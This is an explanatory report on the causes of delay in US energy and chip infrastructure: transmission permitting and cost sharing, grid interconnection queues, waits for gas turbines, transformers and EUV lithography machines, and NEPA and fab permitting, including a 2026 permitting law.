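| Planning | 1.7 years (California) |
| Agreeing who pays | varies, and can end the project |
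| Engineering, surveys and preparing the application | 2.4 years (California) |
| State permit | 3.4 years (California) |
| Full federal environmental review, where required | 4.3 years |
| Land rights | varies, usually alongside other stages |
| Lawsuits | from nothing to many years |
| Final engineering, purchasing and construction | 4.2 years (California) |

The Californian figures are averages for seven large projects in the Public Advocates Office's *Transmission Project Development Timelines in California* (2023). The office represents electricity customers before the state's utility regulator. The projects took an average of 11 years and 9 months in total, although a few were new equipment for existing lines. The federal figure comes from a different set of lines, and federal and state reviews can overlap, so the rows can't be added together to get the time for a single project.

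The Public Advocates Office's *Transmission Data Dashboard 2025* (2025) covers a later and larger sample of 76 Californian projects, which took less time, averaging between eight and nine years. State permitting took 25–28% of that time, or a little over two years. Waiting for the developer to submit an application took 34–44%, or about three to four years.

Some of that waiting looks avoidable. Developers who won a project through competitive bidding applied in 1.4 years on average, about half the time established utilities took. But the 1.4 years starts only when the grid operator picks a winner, so the real difference may be smaller.

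### Who pays?

Suppose a $3 billion line carries wind power from one state, across a second, to customers in a third. It is worth $1 billion to the first state, nothing to the second and $4 billion to the third. The line is worth building because its benefits total $5 billion, but if the three states split the cost equally, the second pays $1 billion and gets nothing. The third state could pay for everything and still gain $1 billion. Even then, the second state's regulator would have to tell landowners to accept a line that does nothing for them.

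Regulators often refuse permits for transmission lines. The R Street Institute's *State Permitting Challenges* describes disputes over how to share costs between states as a common reason. It adds that states in the middle of a route are more likely to approve a line when they can negotiate changes that benefit their own residents.

Federal rules have required neighbouring regions to coordinate their planning since 2011. *Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this process has produced no lines between regions.

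In 2005, Congress tried to get around state vetoes by letting federal regulators approve a line inside a designated corridor if a state had withheld approval for more than a year. According to the Niskanen Center, courts later threw out the first corridors and part of the regulators' interpretation of the law. Congress strengthened the regulators' power in 2021, but in 2026 the Department of Energy dropped three more proposed corridors and called the process ineffective (*Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors*).

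### SunZia

SunZia is a 550-mile line that carries wind power from central New Mexico to Arizona, and about two-thirds of the electricity goes on to California. It took 20 years:

| Period | Main activity | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to May 2009 | Early planning | about 3 |
| May 2009 to early 2015 | First federal review | nearly 6 |
| Early 2015 to December 2020 | State approvals and a dispute over the route | nearly 6 |
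| December 2020 to June 2023 | Second federal review, for a new route | 2.5 |
| September 2023 to June 2026 | Construction | 2.75 |

The route passed close to the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and the Army objected. Federal officials tried to solve this by having the developer bury about five miles of the line, according to the Bureau of Land Management (2023), which led the review. They approved the route in 2015, but the developer still needed state and local permits, and rights of way from private and state landowners, as the Interior Department noted at the time.

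Arizona approved the line in February 2016, but New Mexico turned it down in September 2018, according to *SunZia Status*, a page kept by the local Cascabel Working Group. The office of Senator Heinrich of New Mexico, who helped broker a new route, dates the refusal to 2017. It says regulators found the application too vague about where the line would go and invited the developer to try again.

Negotiators then spent about two years on a route that avoided the missile range. *Largest US renewable project begins generating electricity* (Storrow, 2026) reports that the change also satisfied bird conservation groups. But a new route across federal land needed a new federal review. The developer applied on 21 December 2020 and received final approval on 15 June 2023, according to the government's Permitting Dashboard. Crews broke ground that September, Audubon reported, and finished the project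 in June 2026. Native American tribes are still challenging the line in court, arguing that officials did not properly consult them about cultural sites.

Federal agencies spent about eight of SunZia's 20 years reviewing it, so the project would still have taken about 12 years if those reviews had been instant. If the Army, New Mexico and the developer had agreed on the final route during the first review, most of the eight years between early 2015 and June 2023 might have been unnecessary.

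### Is federal review the main cause?

Most lines never go through a full federal review. Manitius, Cavert and Kelly (2024), in *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting*, found 33 new lines with an environmental impact statement completed or in progress between 2010 and 2020, equivalent to 3.5% of the 947 lines that entered service in those years. The reviews took 4.3 years on average, with a median of 3.7 and a range of 1 to 11.

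But these were mostly long lines. They averaged 192 miles, compared with 26 for all new lines, and Manitius and colleagues say they represent 26% of all new line miles. That share is probably too high, because the 33 lines include several that were unfinished in 2020, such as SunZia, while the total covers only lines already in service. Removing just five of the largest unfinished lines, which total 2,348 miles, cuts the share to about 16%.

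For 15 of the lines that the same table lists as complete, the median time from proposal to completion was seven years. The median federal review took three years, and crews typically finished about three years after the final federal decision. So even for these lines, the review took less than half of the time.

That sample leaves out the worst cases, because lines with very slow reviews were less likely to be finished. Boardman to Hemingway, a 290-mile line between Oregon and Idaho, spent 11 years in federal review and was still unbuilt when the data came out in 2024. Reviews took nearly five months longer for each extra 100 miles of line, but length explains only about a sixth of the variation.

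The Niskanen Center concludes that, for many lines, federal permitting may matter less than problems such as planning and cost sharing. R Street, a free-market think tank, considers state permitting a greater barrier than federal permitting. It admits that nobody has comprehensive permitting data and that the effects of state and federal rules are hard to separate.

The environmental group NRDC argues in *White House and DOE Announce Initiatives to Accelerate Transmission Line Development* that federal reviews "are not a significant source of delay". That claim is reasonable for a short line on private land, but not for the SunZia or Boardman to Hemingway lines.

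California provides some evidence that permits are only part of the problem. The state regulator, the CPUC, compared projects approved by the grid operator and found that the 41 that needed no state permit entered service an average of 5.4 years late, while the ten that needed one were 5.2 to 5.5 years late, depending on the type of permit. Ten projects is a small sample, and the CPUC has an interest in showing that its permits aren't to blame. Still, something other than state permits must have delayed the other 41. One likely cause is that utilities have more work than they can handle. In 2023 the utility PG&E had 67 projects in planning, engineering or construction just to connect new power plants and other resources.

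Lawsuits can add years to either kind of review. The regional grid operator approved Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line from Iowa to Wisconsin, in 2011. Its owners switched it on in September 2024, after long legal and permitting disputes over its route through a wildlife refuge.

Federal regulators can approve the route of an interstate gas pipeline themselves, so comparing pipelines with power lines might show how much state approval matters. Shreve and colleagues found that builders completed an average of 534 miles of large pipeline a year between 2020 and 2024, but only 345 miles of high-voltage line. The study's publisher, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), later reported that the government had revised its figures for 2023 and 2024. The revision raises the average for power lines to about 537 miles a year, which eliminates the gap. Federal approval may still speed up individual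 pipelines, but these totals no longer support the argument that state approval slows power lines.

### How much the United States builds

The United States completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line (345 kilovolts or more) in 2013. It completed about 450 miles in 2023 and 888 in 2024, according to revised figures. Shreve and colleagues calculate that the country needs roughly 5,000 miles a year, based on federal modelling of future demand.

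The July 2026 draft of the Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) gives a much higher count, with utilities energising between 8,700 and 12,500 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2023. A circuit-mile is a mile of one electrical circuit, so a mile of towers carrying two circuits counts twice. The study also includes lower-voltage lines, and upgrades and rebuilds of old ones.

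Both sets of figures can be right. Utilities do a lot of work on lines inside their own territories, where they need fewer approvals and already know who will pay. They built 98% of the circuit-miles in the study there. But the country rarely builds long new lines, so a shortage of crews and equipment probably isn't the main reason for the low totals.

Planning has started to improve. The draft study lists several large new programmes, including $21.8 billion of lines in the Midwest and a $33 billion investment in western Texas. In February, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2026) reported progress in several regions but said many were still moving too slowly.

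### How Texas went faster

Texas proposed a set of lines to its windy western areas in 2005 and completed them in 2013, according to S&P Global (2025). The eight years this took were only two fewer than the national average of ten, but Texas built a whole network in that time. By comparison, SunZia's developers needed 17 years just to start construction.

The state had two big advantages. It runs most of its own grid, so it didn't need its neighbours to agree on the route or the cost. It also planned the lines before the wind farms existed and spread the cost across customers, so no single developer had to pay for a line that others would use.

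Short lines in Texas can be completed very quickly. The grid operator approved three lines of 13 to 19 miles in 2022, and all were in service by the end of 2024. State regulators review a line faster if the grid operator has designated it as critical. A short line also involves fewer landowners, so the same process wouldn't necessarily get a 550-mile line built in two years.

### Waiting to connect a power plant

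A new power plant needs permission to connect to the grid, even if a line already runs nearby. The developer applies to the grid operator, whose engineers work out whether the plant would overload the network and which upgrades would prevent this. The answer depends on which other plants go ahead, so the engineers study applications in order or in batches.

Suppose three planned solar farms need a $90 million upgrade and agree to pay $30 million each. If one drops out, the other two owe $45 million each. One of them may then drop out too, leaving the last to pay the full $90 million. The engineers may have to redo the study each time. Developers often can't tell what a connection will cost until they apply, which encourages them to submit several applications and keep the cheapest. The extra applications make the queue longer for everyone.

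The average wait from application to operation rose from less than two years in 2008 to nearly five in 2023, according to Wiser and colleagues. Interconnection.fyi's figures suggest that the wait has begun to fall, with a median of 4.8 years in the first half of 2026. Berlin and Willey estimate that about 2,290 GW of capacity is still waiting. Building all of it would almost triple the country's capacity, but developers won't build it all.

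Grid operators have begun to filter out weaker applications earlier. California's grid operator received 541 connection requests in one batch, then changed its rules in 2024 and asked developers to apply again. They resubmitted only 255, and 145 remained active after the operator scored them in 2025. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all the connection requests ever made in California, so many of the projects that dropped out would probably have failed anyway.

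Filtering speeds up the studies but not the construction of upgrades. A plant that needs a long new line before it can operate may still have to wait the full decade.

### Getting more from existing routes

Utilities can avoid much of this process by replacing the wires on a line they already own, which engineers call reconductoring. Modern wires can carry more current without sagging too far, so the existing towers can often stay. The utility also keeps its route and most of its land rights. The Department of Energy created a faster environmental review for such upgrades in 2024. In October 2025, the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to the utility AEP to rewire or rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of line in five states.

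Another option is dynamic line rating, which uses sensors and weather data to calculate how much power a line can safely carry at any given moment. Wind cools the wires, so this limit is often higher than the fixed one operators normally use. Dynamic line rating needs no new wires or towers, so installing it should take months rather than years.

Replacing wires can still be slow. The Public Advocates Office's 2023 study included seven smaller projects, including two reconductoring projects and four substations, which took an average of 10 years and 3 months. The utilities spent four years of that preparing their applications, and only 2.8 years on final engineering, purchasing and construction. A utility that started promptly and needed no state permit could probably finish in about three years. But crews may have to switch off parts of the line while they work, which limits how much they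 can do when demand is high.

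## Why do buyers wait years for turbines, transformers and lithography machines?

Buyers of large gas turbines spend most of their wait in a queue while the manufacturer builds turbines for earlier customers. Just after the pandemic, a new turbine took about two years to arrive. It now takes five or more, as Javier Cavada of the Japanese manufacturer Mitsubishi Power said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). The wait has grown because demand has risen, not because turbines take three years longer to build. Yearly demand for gas-fired capacity has passed 100 gigawatts (GW), more than three times the average for the decade before the pandemic.

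### How long does one machine take to make?

Making a large turbine, including its parts, takes roughly two years at most, because buyers used to wait two years in total and some of that may have been time in the queue.

A similar estimate is possible for large transformers, for which participants in the Norton Rose Fulbright discussion quoted waits of 18 to 48 months. A factory that delivers in 18 months must design and build the transformer within that time, although the biggest units probably take more work.

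The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML says each machine until recently took about 22 weeks from the start of production in its cleanrooms to shipping, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Buyers wait more than a year, so at least 30 weeks of the wait fall outside ASML's cleanrooms. Suppliers need some of that time to make the mirrors, lasers and other parts.

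| Machine | Time to make one | Recent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | up to about 2 years, including parts | 3 to more than 5 years |
| Large transformer | up to about 18 months for some models, including parts | 18 to 48 months |
| EUV lithography machine | 22 weeks of assembly and testing, falling to 15–16 | more than a year |

Making each machine faster doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. Suppose a factory finishes 20 turbines a year, spends two years on each and has orders for 100. A new customer waits five years. If the factory learns to make a turbine in one year but still finishes only 20 a year, the new customer still waits five years, and the factory just starts on their turbine later. The wait is the longer of two times:

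wait = max(orders ahead ÷ annual output, time to make one machine)

Gas turbine buyers now wait much longer for manufacturing to start than for the turbine to be built, so the delivery date depends almost entirely on how many turbines the manufacturer has already sold and how many it can finish each year.

### GE Vernova's queue

The power equipment company GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of this, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, in which a customer pays for a place in the production schedule before placing a firm order.

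The company expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take 116 ÷ 20 = 5.8 years to deliver everything, until spring 2032. But GE Vernova plans to raise its output to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output in 2027 and 2029 falls about halfway between the targets on either side, the queue shrinks like this:

| Period | Output (GW) | Left at the end (GW) |
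|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 22 | 84 |
| 2028 | 24 | 60 |
| 2029 | 27 | 33 |
| 2030 | 30 | 3 |

The last 3 GW would take about five weeks, so a customer who signed in July 2026 would get a turbine in early 2031. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, likewise said in July 2026 that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A simple-cycle plant needs another year of work after its turbine arrives, according to the formula that Newkirk and colleagues use, so it would start operating in early 2032.

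The planned expansion saves this customer about 14 months compared with constant output of 20 GW a year. But it may not happen on time. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, and it needs to average 5 GW a quarter to produce 20 GW a year. Shipments of such large machines vary a lot from quarter to quarter, so one low figure doesn't prove the company will miss its target. If output stayed at 3 GW a quarter, however, the queue would take almost ten years to clear.

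Customers could also shorten the queue by dropping out. If a third of the reservations lapsed, the remaining 95 GW would clear in spring 2030, more than eight months sooner. Developers have withdrawn most of their applications for US grid connections, but turbine customers are likely to be more committed because reservations cost money and turbines are scarce. In the second quarter, customers converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders.

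The queue for turbines has grown quickly. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its turbine contracts rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025. It later reported 83 GW at the end of that year, 100 GW in March 2026 and 116 GW in June. At an output of 20 GW a year, a new customer's wait would have grown from under three years to almost six in twelve months, even if each turbine took no longer to make.

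GE Vernova's contracts rose by 16 GW in the second quarter of 2026 even though it shipped 3 GW, so it must have signed about 19 GW of new ones, nearly a full year of planned output. It expected the total to grow more slowly after that, reaching at least 125 GW by December. On the output schedule above, a customer who signed at the end of 2026 with 125 GW ahead of them would get a turbine in autumn 2031. That is a little under five years, roughly the same wait as in July.

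Waits would return to two years by the end of 2030 only if orders slumped severely. At 30 GW a year, a two-year queue is 60 GW. GE Vernova would have delivered all but 3 GW of its current contracts by then, so to keep the queue that short it could sign only 57 GW of new ones in four and a half years. It signed a third of that in the second quarter of 2026.

So far there is little sign of a slump. GE Vernova's third-quarter orders reached $29.3 billion, more than twice its revenue of $12.6 billion (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). Those totals include grid equipment, wind turbines and maintenance, so they can't be converted into gigawatts of gas turbines.

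### Why quoted waits run from three to six years

Some of the range comes from differences between manufacturers. Germany's Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of 69 GW at the end of June 2026 and had shipped 6 GW in the previous three months (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). At that rate, 24 GW a year, the backlog would take 2.9 years to clear, which is consistent with the lead times of three years or more that the company's executives described.

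Siemens Energy's advantage may not last. It took 15 GW of new orders in the same quarter, so its backlog grew by 9 GW, or about four and a half months of output. In November its executives suggested that high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Turbine makers benefit when customers believe this, because buyers who expect the queue to grow have a reason to order now.

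The length of GE Vernova's queue also depends heavily on whether reservations are counted. At 20 GW a year, its 53 GW of firm orders would take 2.7 years to fill, while orders and reservations together would take 5.8. A new customer would wait about 2.7 years if none of the reservations ahead of it became orders, and longer if some did.

A total in gigawatts also combines different products. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 heavy-duty turbines and 61 smaller aeroderivative ones, which are based on aircraft engines. The smaller turbines arrive sooner, partly because they need different parts.

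The longest quoted waits may partly reflect customers who don't want a turbine any earlier. Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, four and a half to eight and a half years away. A utility planning to replace an old plant in 2034 can sign now to secure its place, so its eight-year wait is weak evidence of how soon a buyer in a hurry could get a turbine.

Newkirk and colleagues assumed a 36-month wait, which is realistic for a buyer with a good place in the right manufacturer's queue but too short for most new customers.

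### Transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity, and almost every large power plant, data centre and factory needs at least one big one. Manufacturers don't report transformer backlogs in a unit as easy to compare as gigawatts of turbines, but GE Vernova's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its electrification business, which makes transformers and other grid equipment, had $42.2 billion of unfilled equipment orders in October 2026 and revenue of $3.9 billion in the latest quarter, according to Phillips. At that rate, it had about 2.7 years of work.

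The 32-month figure is an average for the whole business, including switchgear and large grid projects as well as transformers. Some of the revenue comes from services, so the equipment queue is probably a little longer. Still, 32 months is near the middle of the 18 to 48 months that transformer buyers described.

Unlike the turbine queue, this one has hardly lengthened. The equipment backlog rose by 60%, but revenue rose by 51%, so the time needed to clear the backlog went up by only about two months. Some of the growth in both figures came from buying the rest of Prolec GE, a transformer maker, for about $5.3 billion.

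Buying another manufacturer gives GE Vernova more orders and factories, but it doesn't increase the total supply of transformers. Its $9 billion agreement to buy Trench Group, which makes other high-voltage equipment, likewise adds no manufacturing capacity. Siemens Energy, however, plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030, Penrod reported. That would cut a three-year queue to two years if its orders stayed at their present level, which is unlikely.

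Large transformers are difficult to mass-produce because many are designed for one site. Workers stack thin sheets of steel into a core and wind insulated copper around cylinders that fit over it. They dry the assembly in a vacuum oven because moisture weakens the paper insulation. Then they fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at high voltage. If they find a fault in this final test, they may have to take the transformer apart.

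Two of these steps are hard to expand quickly. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce the energy lost as heat, and only a limited number of mills make it. Winding a large coil is mostly skilled handwork, and new workers need long training to do it reliably. A manufacturer that built a second winding hall therefore couldn't fully use it until it had found more steel and trained more workers.

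Standard transformer designs would help with the labour, because workers learn faster when they wind the same coil repeatedly, and machines can do more of the winding. Standard designs would also let a factory build transformers before it had a buyer for each one. But utilities would have to accept a less exact fit with their existing equipment.

### The companies behind the turbine makers

Cavada blames the turbine shortage on the capacity of the whole supply chain rather than on a lack of demand or money. A turbine maker's output is limited by its scarcest part. Suppose it can assemble 30 turbines a year, but its suppliers can cast blades for only 22 and forge rotor parts for 26, so it finishes 22. Doubling the assembly hall would not raise output, and doubling the supply of blades would raise it only to 26.

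Blades are a likely bottleneck in turbine production. Those nearest the flame operate in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and air flowing through narrow internal channels keeps them cool enough to survive. To make one, a foundry pours a nickel alloy around a ceramic core in a vacuum, then cools it slowly from one end so that the metal solidifies as aligned crystals or a single crystal. Workers then dissolve the core and inspect the blade for hidden flaws. Few foundries can do this well, and many of them also supply jet engine makers, which compete for the same furnaces and staff.

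A turbine's rotor needs large forgings, which are pieces of metal pressed into shape while hot. Few presses can handle the largest pieces, and those presses also make parts for generators and nuclear reactors. A forging company could order another press, but one that large also takes a long time to build and deliver. Many suppliers hesitate to buy one because demand may fall before it has paid for itself.

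GE Vernova is expanding mainly by adding machines to its existing factories. Turbomachinery Magazine reported that the company had installed about 325 by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Strazik has said that much of the extra capacity needed for 30 GW a year will also fit in the existing buildings. The expansion started well before this year's surge. Utility Dive reported in late 2025 that the company had added hundreds of manufacturing workers as well as machines.

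This approach avoids the years it can take to find a site and build a new factory. It is enough if machining or assembly in GE Vernova's own plants limits output. But it can't fix a shortage of blades from an outside foundry, so the 30 GW target also depends on suppliers raising their output by about half between 2026 and 2030.

*Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American turbine market while the three biggest manufacturers expand. Its return will shorten waits if it has idle capacity and its own sources of parts. If it has to buy blades from foundries that are already full, some of its turbines will replace ones that another company would have made.

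### How ASML plans to make more machines in the same cleanrooms

ASML is trying to expand much faster than GE Vernova. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85. It was studying another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year if it applies to the 2027 figure. ASML had already raised its 2026 figure from the "at least 60" reported in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

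ASML doesn't expect to need new cleanroom space for this, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It plans to cut the time each machine spends in the cleanroom from 22 weeks to 15 or 16. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, said ASML could do fewer tests without lowering quality, and that customers were open to this. ASML is also moving cleanroom space from research to production and working with suppliers to remove bottlenecks.

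Simple arithmetic shows how much a shorter production time could achieve. If ASML makes 65 machines a year and each takes 22 weeks, it has about 27 or 28 in its cleanrooms at any time:

machines in progress = 65 × 22 ÷ 52 = 27.5

With the same number of places and 15.5 weeks per machine, it could make 27.5 × 52 ÷ 15.5 = 92 machines a year. That is 42% more, and comfortably above the plan for 2027. Making 110 a year would require about 33 places, 19% more than before, and the space from research would help provide them.

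The gain could be smaller in practice. Dassen said the 22-week figure was from a few quarters earlier, so ASML may already have counted on some of the improvement when it raised its 2026 plan to 65. Skipping tests could also cause delays later if more faults appear at the customer's fab, where engineers still have to install and adjust the machine.

Building each machine faster shortens ASML's queue because each one occupies scarce cleanroom space while it is being built. If ASML finishes one six weeks early, it can start the next six weeks early. In the invented turbine factory, saving time didn't shorten the queue because annual output stayed at 20. A real turbine maker would benefit as ASML does if its assembly halls were full and it had enough parts, but if it were short of blades, the freed space would stay empty.

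ASML also needs more parts for its plan. Ordinary lenses absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so ASML's machines use mirrors instead. Its only supplier of these mirrors is the German company Zeiss, which polishes them to an accuracy of less than the width of an atom. Shorter tests at ASML won't produce 30% more machines in 2027 unless Zeiss can also supply 30% more mirrors.

Buyers will have to queue even with this expansion. ASML was close to fully booked for 2027 by July. In October it said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that these inquiries are not completed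 sales and that the forecasts behind the shortage could still change.

Chipmakers can get some extra output without constructing a new building or waiting in the queue for a complete machine. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. Upgrades and servicing together brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of ASML's sales. An upgrade increases a fab's chip output only if the tools for all the other steps can handle the extra wafers.

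## How much time does permitting take, and would removing it finish projects sooner?

The most thorough US federal environmental review now typically takes a little over two years, and permits for a large fab can take 12 to 18 months. Abolishing these requirements would often save less time than that, because many owners are also waiting for something else. The savings would be largest for projects that face lawsuits or political opposition, which can take longer to get approved than to build.

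### What triggers a federal review?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving or funding it. It therefore applies to a solar farm on federal land, but not to a factory on private land that needs no federal money or permit.

There are three levels of review. Agencies keep lists of routine activities that rarely do much harm, and anything on a list gets a categorical exclusion and needs no detailed study. For other projects, the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study of whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement and take public comments.

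About 99% of federal reviews end at one of the two lighter levels, according to CEQ. Environmental assessments by the Department of Transportation took 9.6 months on average. That figure covers only assessments that officials both started and finished between 2021 and 2023, so it leaves out the slowest ones.

Full environmental impact statements published in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019. Agencies finished 41% of them within two years. An older average of 4.5 years is still widely used. The think tank CSIS, in *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, gives it as the average for 2013–2018 and concludes that fabs needing a full statement would face significant delays. The White House still quotes 4.5 years for energy projects, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

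The typical review now takes about half that long, although a few very slow ones keep the average higher.

NEPA reviews took about 27 months for solar projects and about 45 for wind projects, according to *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future. But Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) found in *How Long Does It Take?* that wind and solar projects under NEPA review made up only a small fraction of the large-scale renewable capacity that opened between 2010 and 2023.

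### What lawsuits add

Opponents can sue over a review, usually by arguing that the agency overlooked something. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, also from Resources for the Future, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed a full statement. They filed almost all of these suits after the agency had made its decision, so any delay from a suit added to the time the review had taken.

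According to Joule Post, the projects challenged in court took 53 months to start operating and the others took 38. The lawsuits may not have caused all of the 15-month difference, because projects that face lawsuits probably also have other opponents and more difficult sites.

Joule Post also cites a much longer delay of 3.9 years, from the Breakthrough Institute's study of federal appeals court cases. Cases that reach an appeals court have usually lasted longer than most, so this is a poor estimate for a typical lawsuit. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects in that study, but an opponent who is likely to lose can still delay a project for years, and some developers give up in that time.

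### The permits a fab needs anyway

State and local governments issue more than 95% of US environmental permits, and a fab needs many of these whether or not it gets federal money. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, who found that permitting a larger fab can take 12 to 18 months. They identified the Clean Air Act as the main obstacle. Under the act, a large source of air pollution needs one permit before construction starts and another to operate.

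Engineers can design much of a fab while officials study its emissions. Exyte allows 14 months for permits and design before construction begins in the United States, compared with 10 in Europe and 6 in Taiwan. If an American fab took 10 months for this stage and everything else stayed the same, it would finish only four months sooner. CSIS says Germany and Canada have approved even their largest infrastructure projects within two years, which is much faster than the slowest American reviews but only slightly faster than the median American review.

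Air permits can also be very quick. Texas took six days to approve the gas plant at the Abilene data centre.

Chipmakers often need to change equipment after a fab opens, and each change can require new approval. Oregon instead sets an emissions limit for the whole site and lets the owner make changes within it. Intel saved hundreds of business days this way, according to a report that CSIS cites. The method mainly helps existing plants, so it would speed up a production ramp or an upgrade more than the start of construction on a new fab.

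Small local governments can run short of permitting staff. In 2022, officials in Malta, New York, were working out of a trailer to process the permits for a single GlobalFoundries plant.

### Did exempt fabs open sooner?

Subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking, would have required a NEPA review for each fab that received one, according to Senator Kelly's office's *Building Chips in America Act* (2024). Industry and government officials feared months or years of delay, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. Congress responded in October 2024 by exempting subsidised fabs that met any one of these conditions:

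- The project had started by the end of 2024.
- The federal support was a loan or loan guarantee.
- Grants and other direct support covered no more than 10% of the project's cost.

Under U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a fab could still face a review for other reasons, such as needing a federal permit to fill a wetland.

Manufacturing Dive lists TSMC's and Intel's projects among those the law exempted from review. TSMC had begun building its first two Arizona fabs years earlier, and the first reached high-volume production in the same quarter that the law passed. The exemption can't have made construction of either fab start sooner, though it may have protected them from an interruption or a lawsuit.

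Micron's planned fab in Clay, New York, still had to go through a full review. Micron first aimed to break ground in June 2024. A year later, TrendForce (2025) reported a fourth delay, to the end of 2025, because officials needed more time for the review. Micron eventually set the groundbreaking for 16 January 2026, about 19 months after the original target.

The planned opening also moved, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to Construction Dive. Micron explained the change by pointing to how long other new American fabs had taken to build, and the county executive blamed labour shortages and longer construction times. (An updated article, Tom's Hardware's *Micron says New York chipmaking fabs still on track* (2025), disputes that the schedule had slipped since mid-2025.)

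Construction Dive's schedule has the fab opening about 55 months after groundbreaking. At that pace, if construction had started in June 2024, the fab would have opened in early 2029, 19 months sooner but still later than planned. This assumes Micron wanted the New York fab as soon as possible. The company moved $1.2 billion of its federal grant to Idaho and accelerated a fab there, so it may have been willing to wait.

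The permit for TSMC's third Arizona fab more clearly held up the start of work, though not necessarily for long.

### When would removing a review help?

A solar developer might start the federal review and apply for a grid connection on the same day. The average solar review takes 27 months, so with two years of construction afterward, the farm would be ready after 51 months. The median plant that opened in 2024 started operating 55 months after its connection request. At that pace, removing the review would not let the farm open sooner.

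A wind farm with a 45-month review and the same construction time would be ready after 69 months. Removing the review would save only 14 months, because the grid connection would still take 55 months. These figures are rough, and some of the 55 months may be spent waiting for permits.

Evidence from places that changed their permitting rules or exempt some projects is mixed. In Australia, the time needed to complete a solar plant halved, with all of the reduction coming before construction. Faster approvals could explain some of that, but so could more experienced developers. In California, transmission projects that needed no state permit were about as late as projects that needed one.

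The US government also has a fast-track program, FAST-41, which sets a public timetable for important projects and coordinates the agencies involved. CSIS notes that fabs have been eligible since August 2022. A public timetable shows which agency is late, but it doesn't necessarily give that agency more staff. The SunZia power line, which is tracked on the FAST-41 public dashboard, completed its second federal review in two and a half years, compared with nearly six for the first. The second review could build on studies from the first, so the timetable doesn't account for all of the time saved.

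The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Resources for the Future likewise says other steps may take just as long. Both claims are reasonable for a typical project, but some projects spend a decade in review and court, and these supply many of the examples in the political debate.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

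In February 2025 CEQ issued a rule withdrawing the government-wide NEPA regulations, and *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made it final. Each agency now relies mainly on its own procedures, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer who needs approval from several agencies may have to deal with several sets of rules. Opponents have sued over the Interior Department's procedures, the National Law Review reports. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a NEPA review has to cover.

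A much larger change came on 3 December 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms. Its main changes for NEPA reviews are these:

| Subject | Before | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue | anyone the decision harmed | people it directly harmed who raised the issue during public comment |
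| If a court finds a flaw | the court could cancel the approval or stop work | the agency corrects the review, and work may continue |
| Other federal approvals after a full statement | no general deadline | 90 or 120 days |

EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports the law's deadlines for other approvals. The law also gives agencies one year to complete an environmental assessment and two years to complete a full environmental impact statement. Congress had already set a two-year limit for full statements in 2023. Most of the statements finished in 2024 took longer, although agencies had begun many of them before the limit existed. Stricter enforcement could make the new deadlines more effective.

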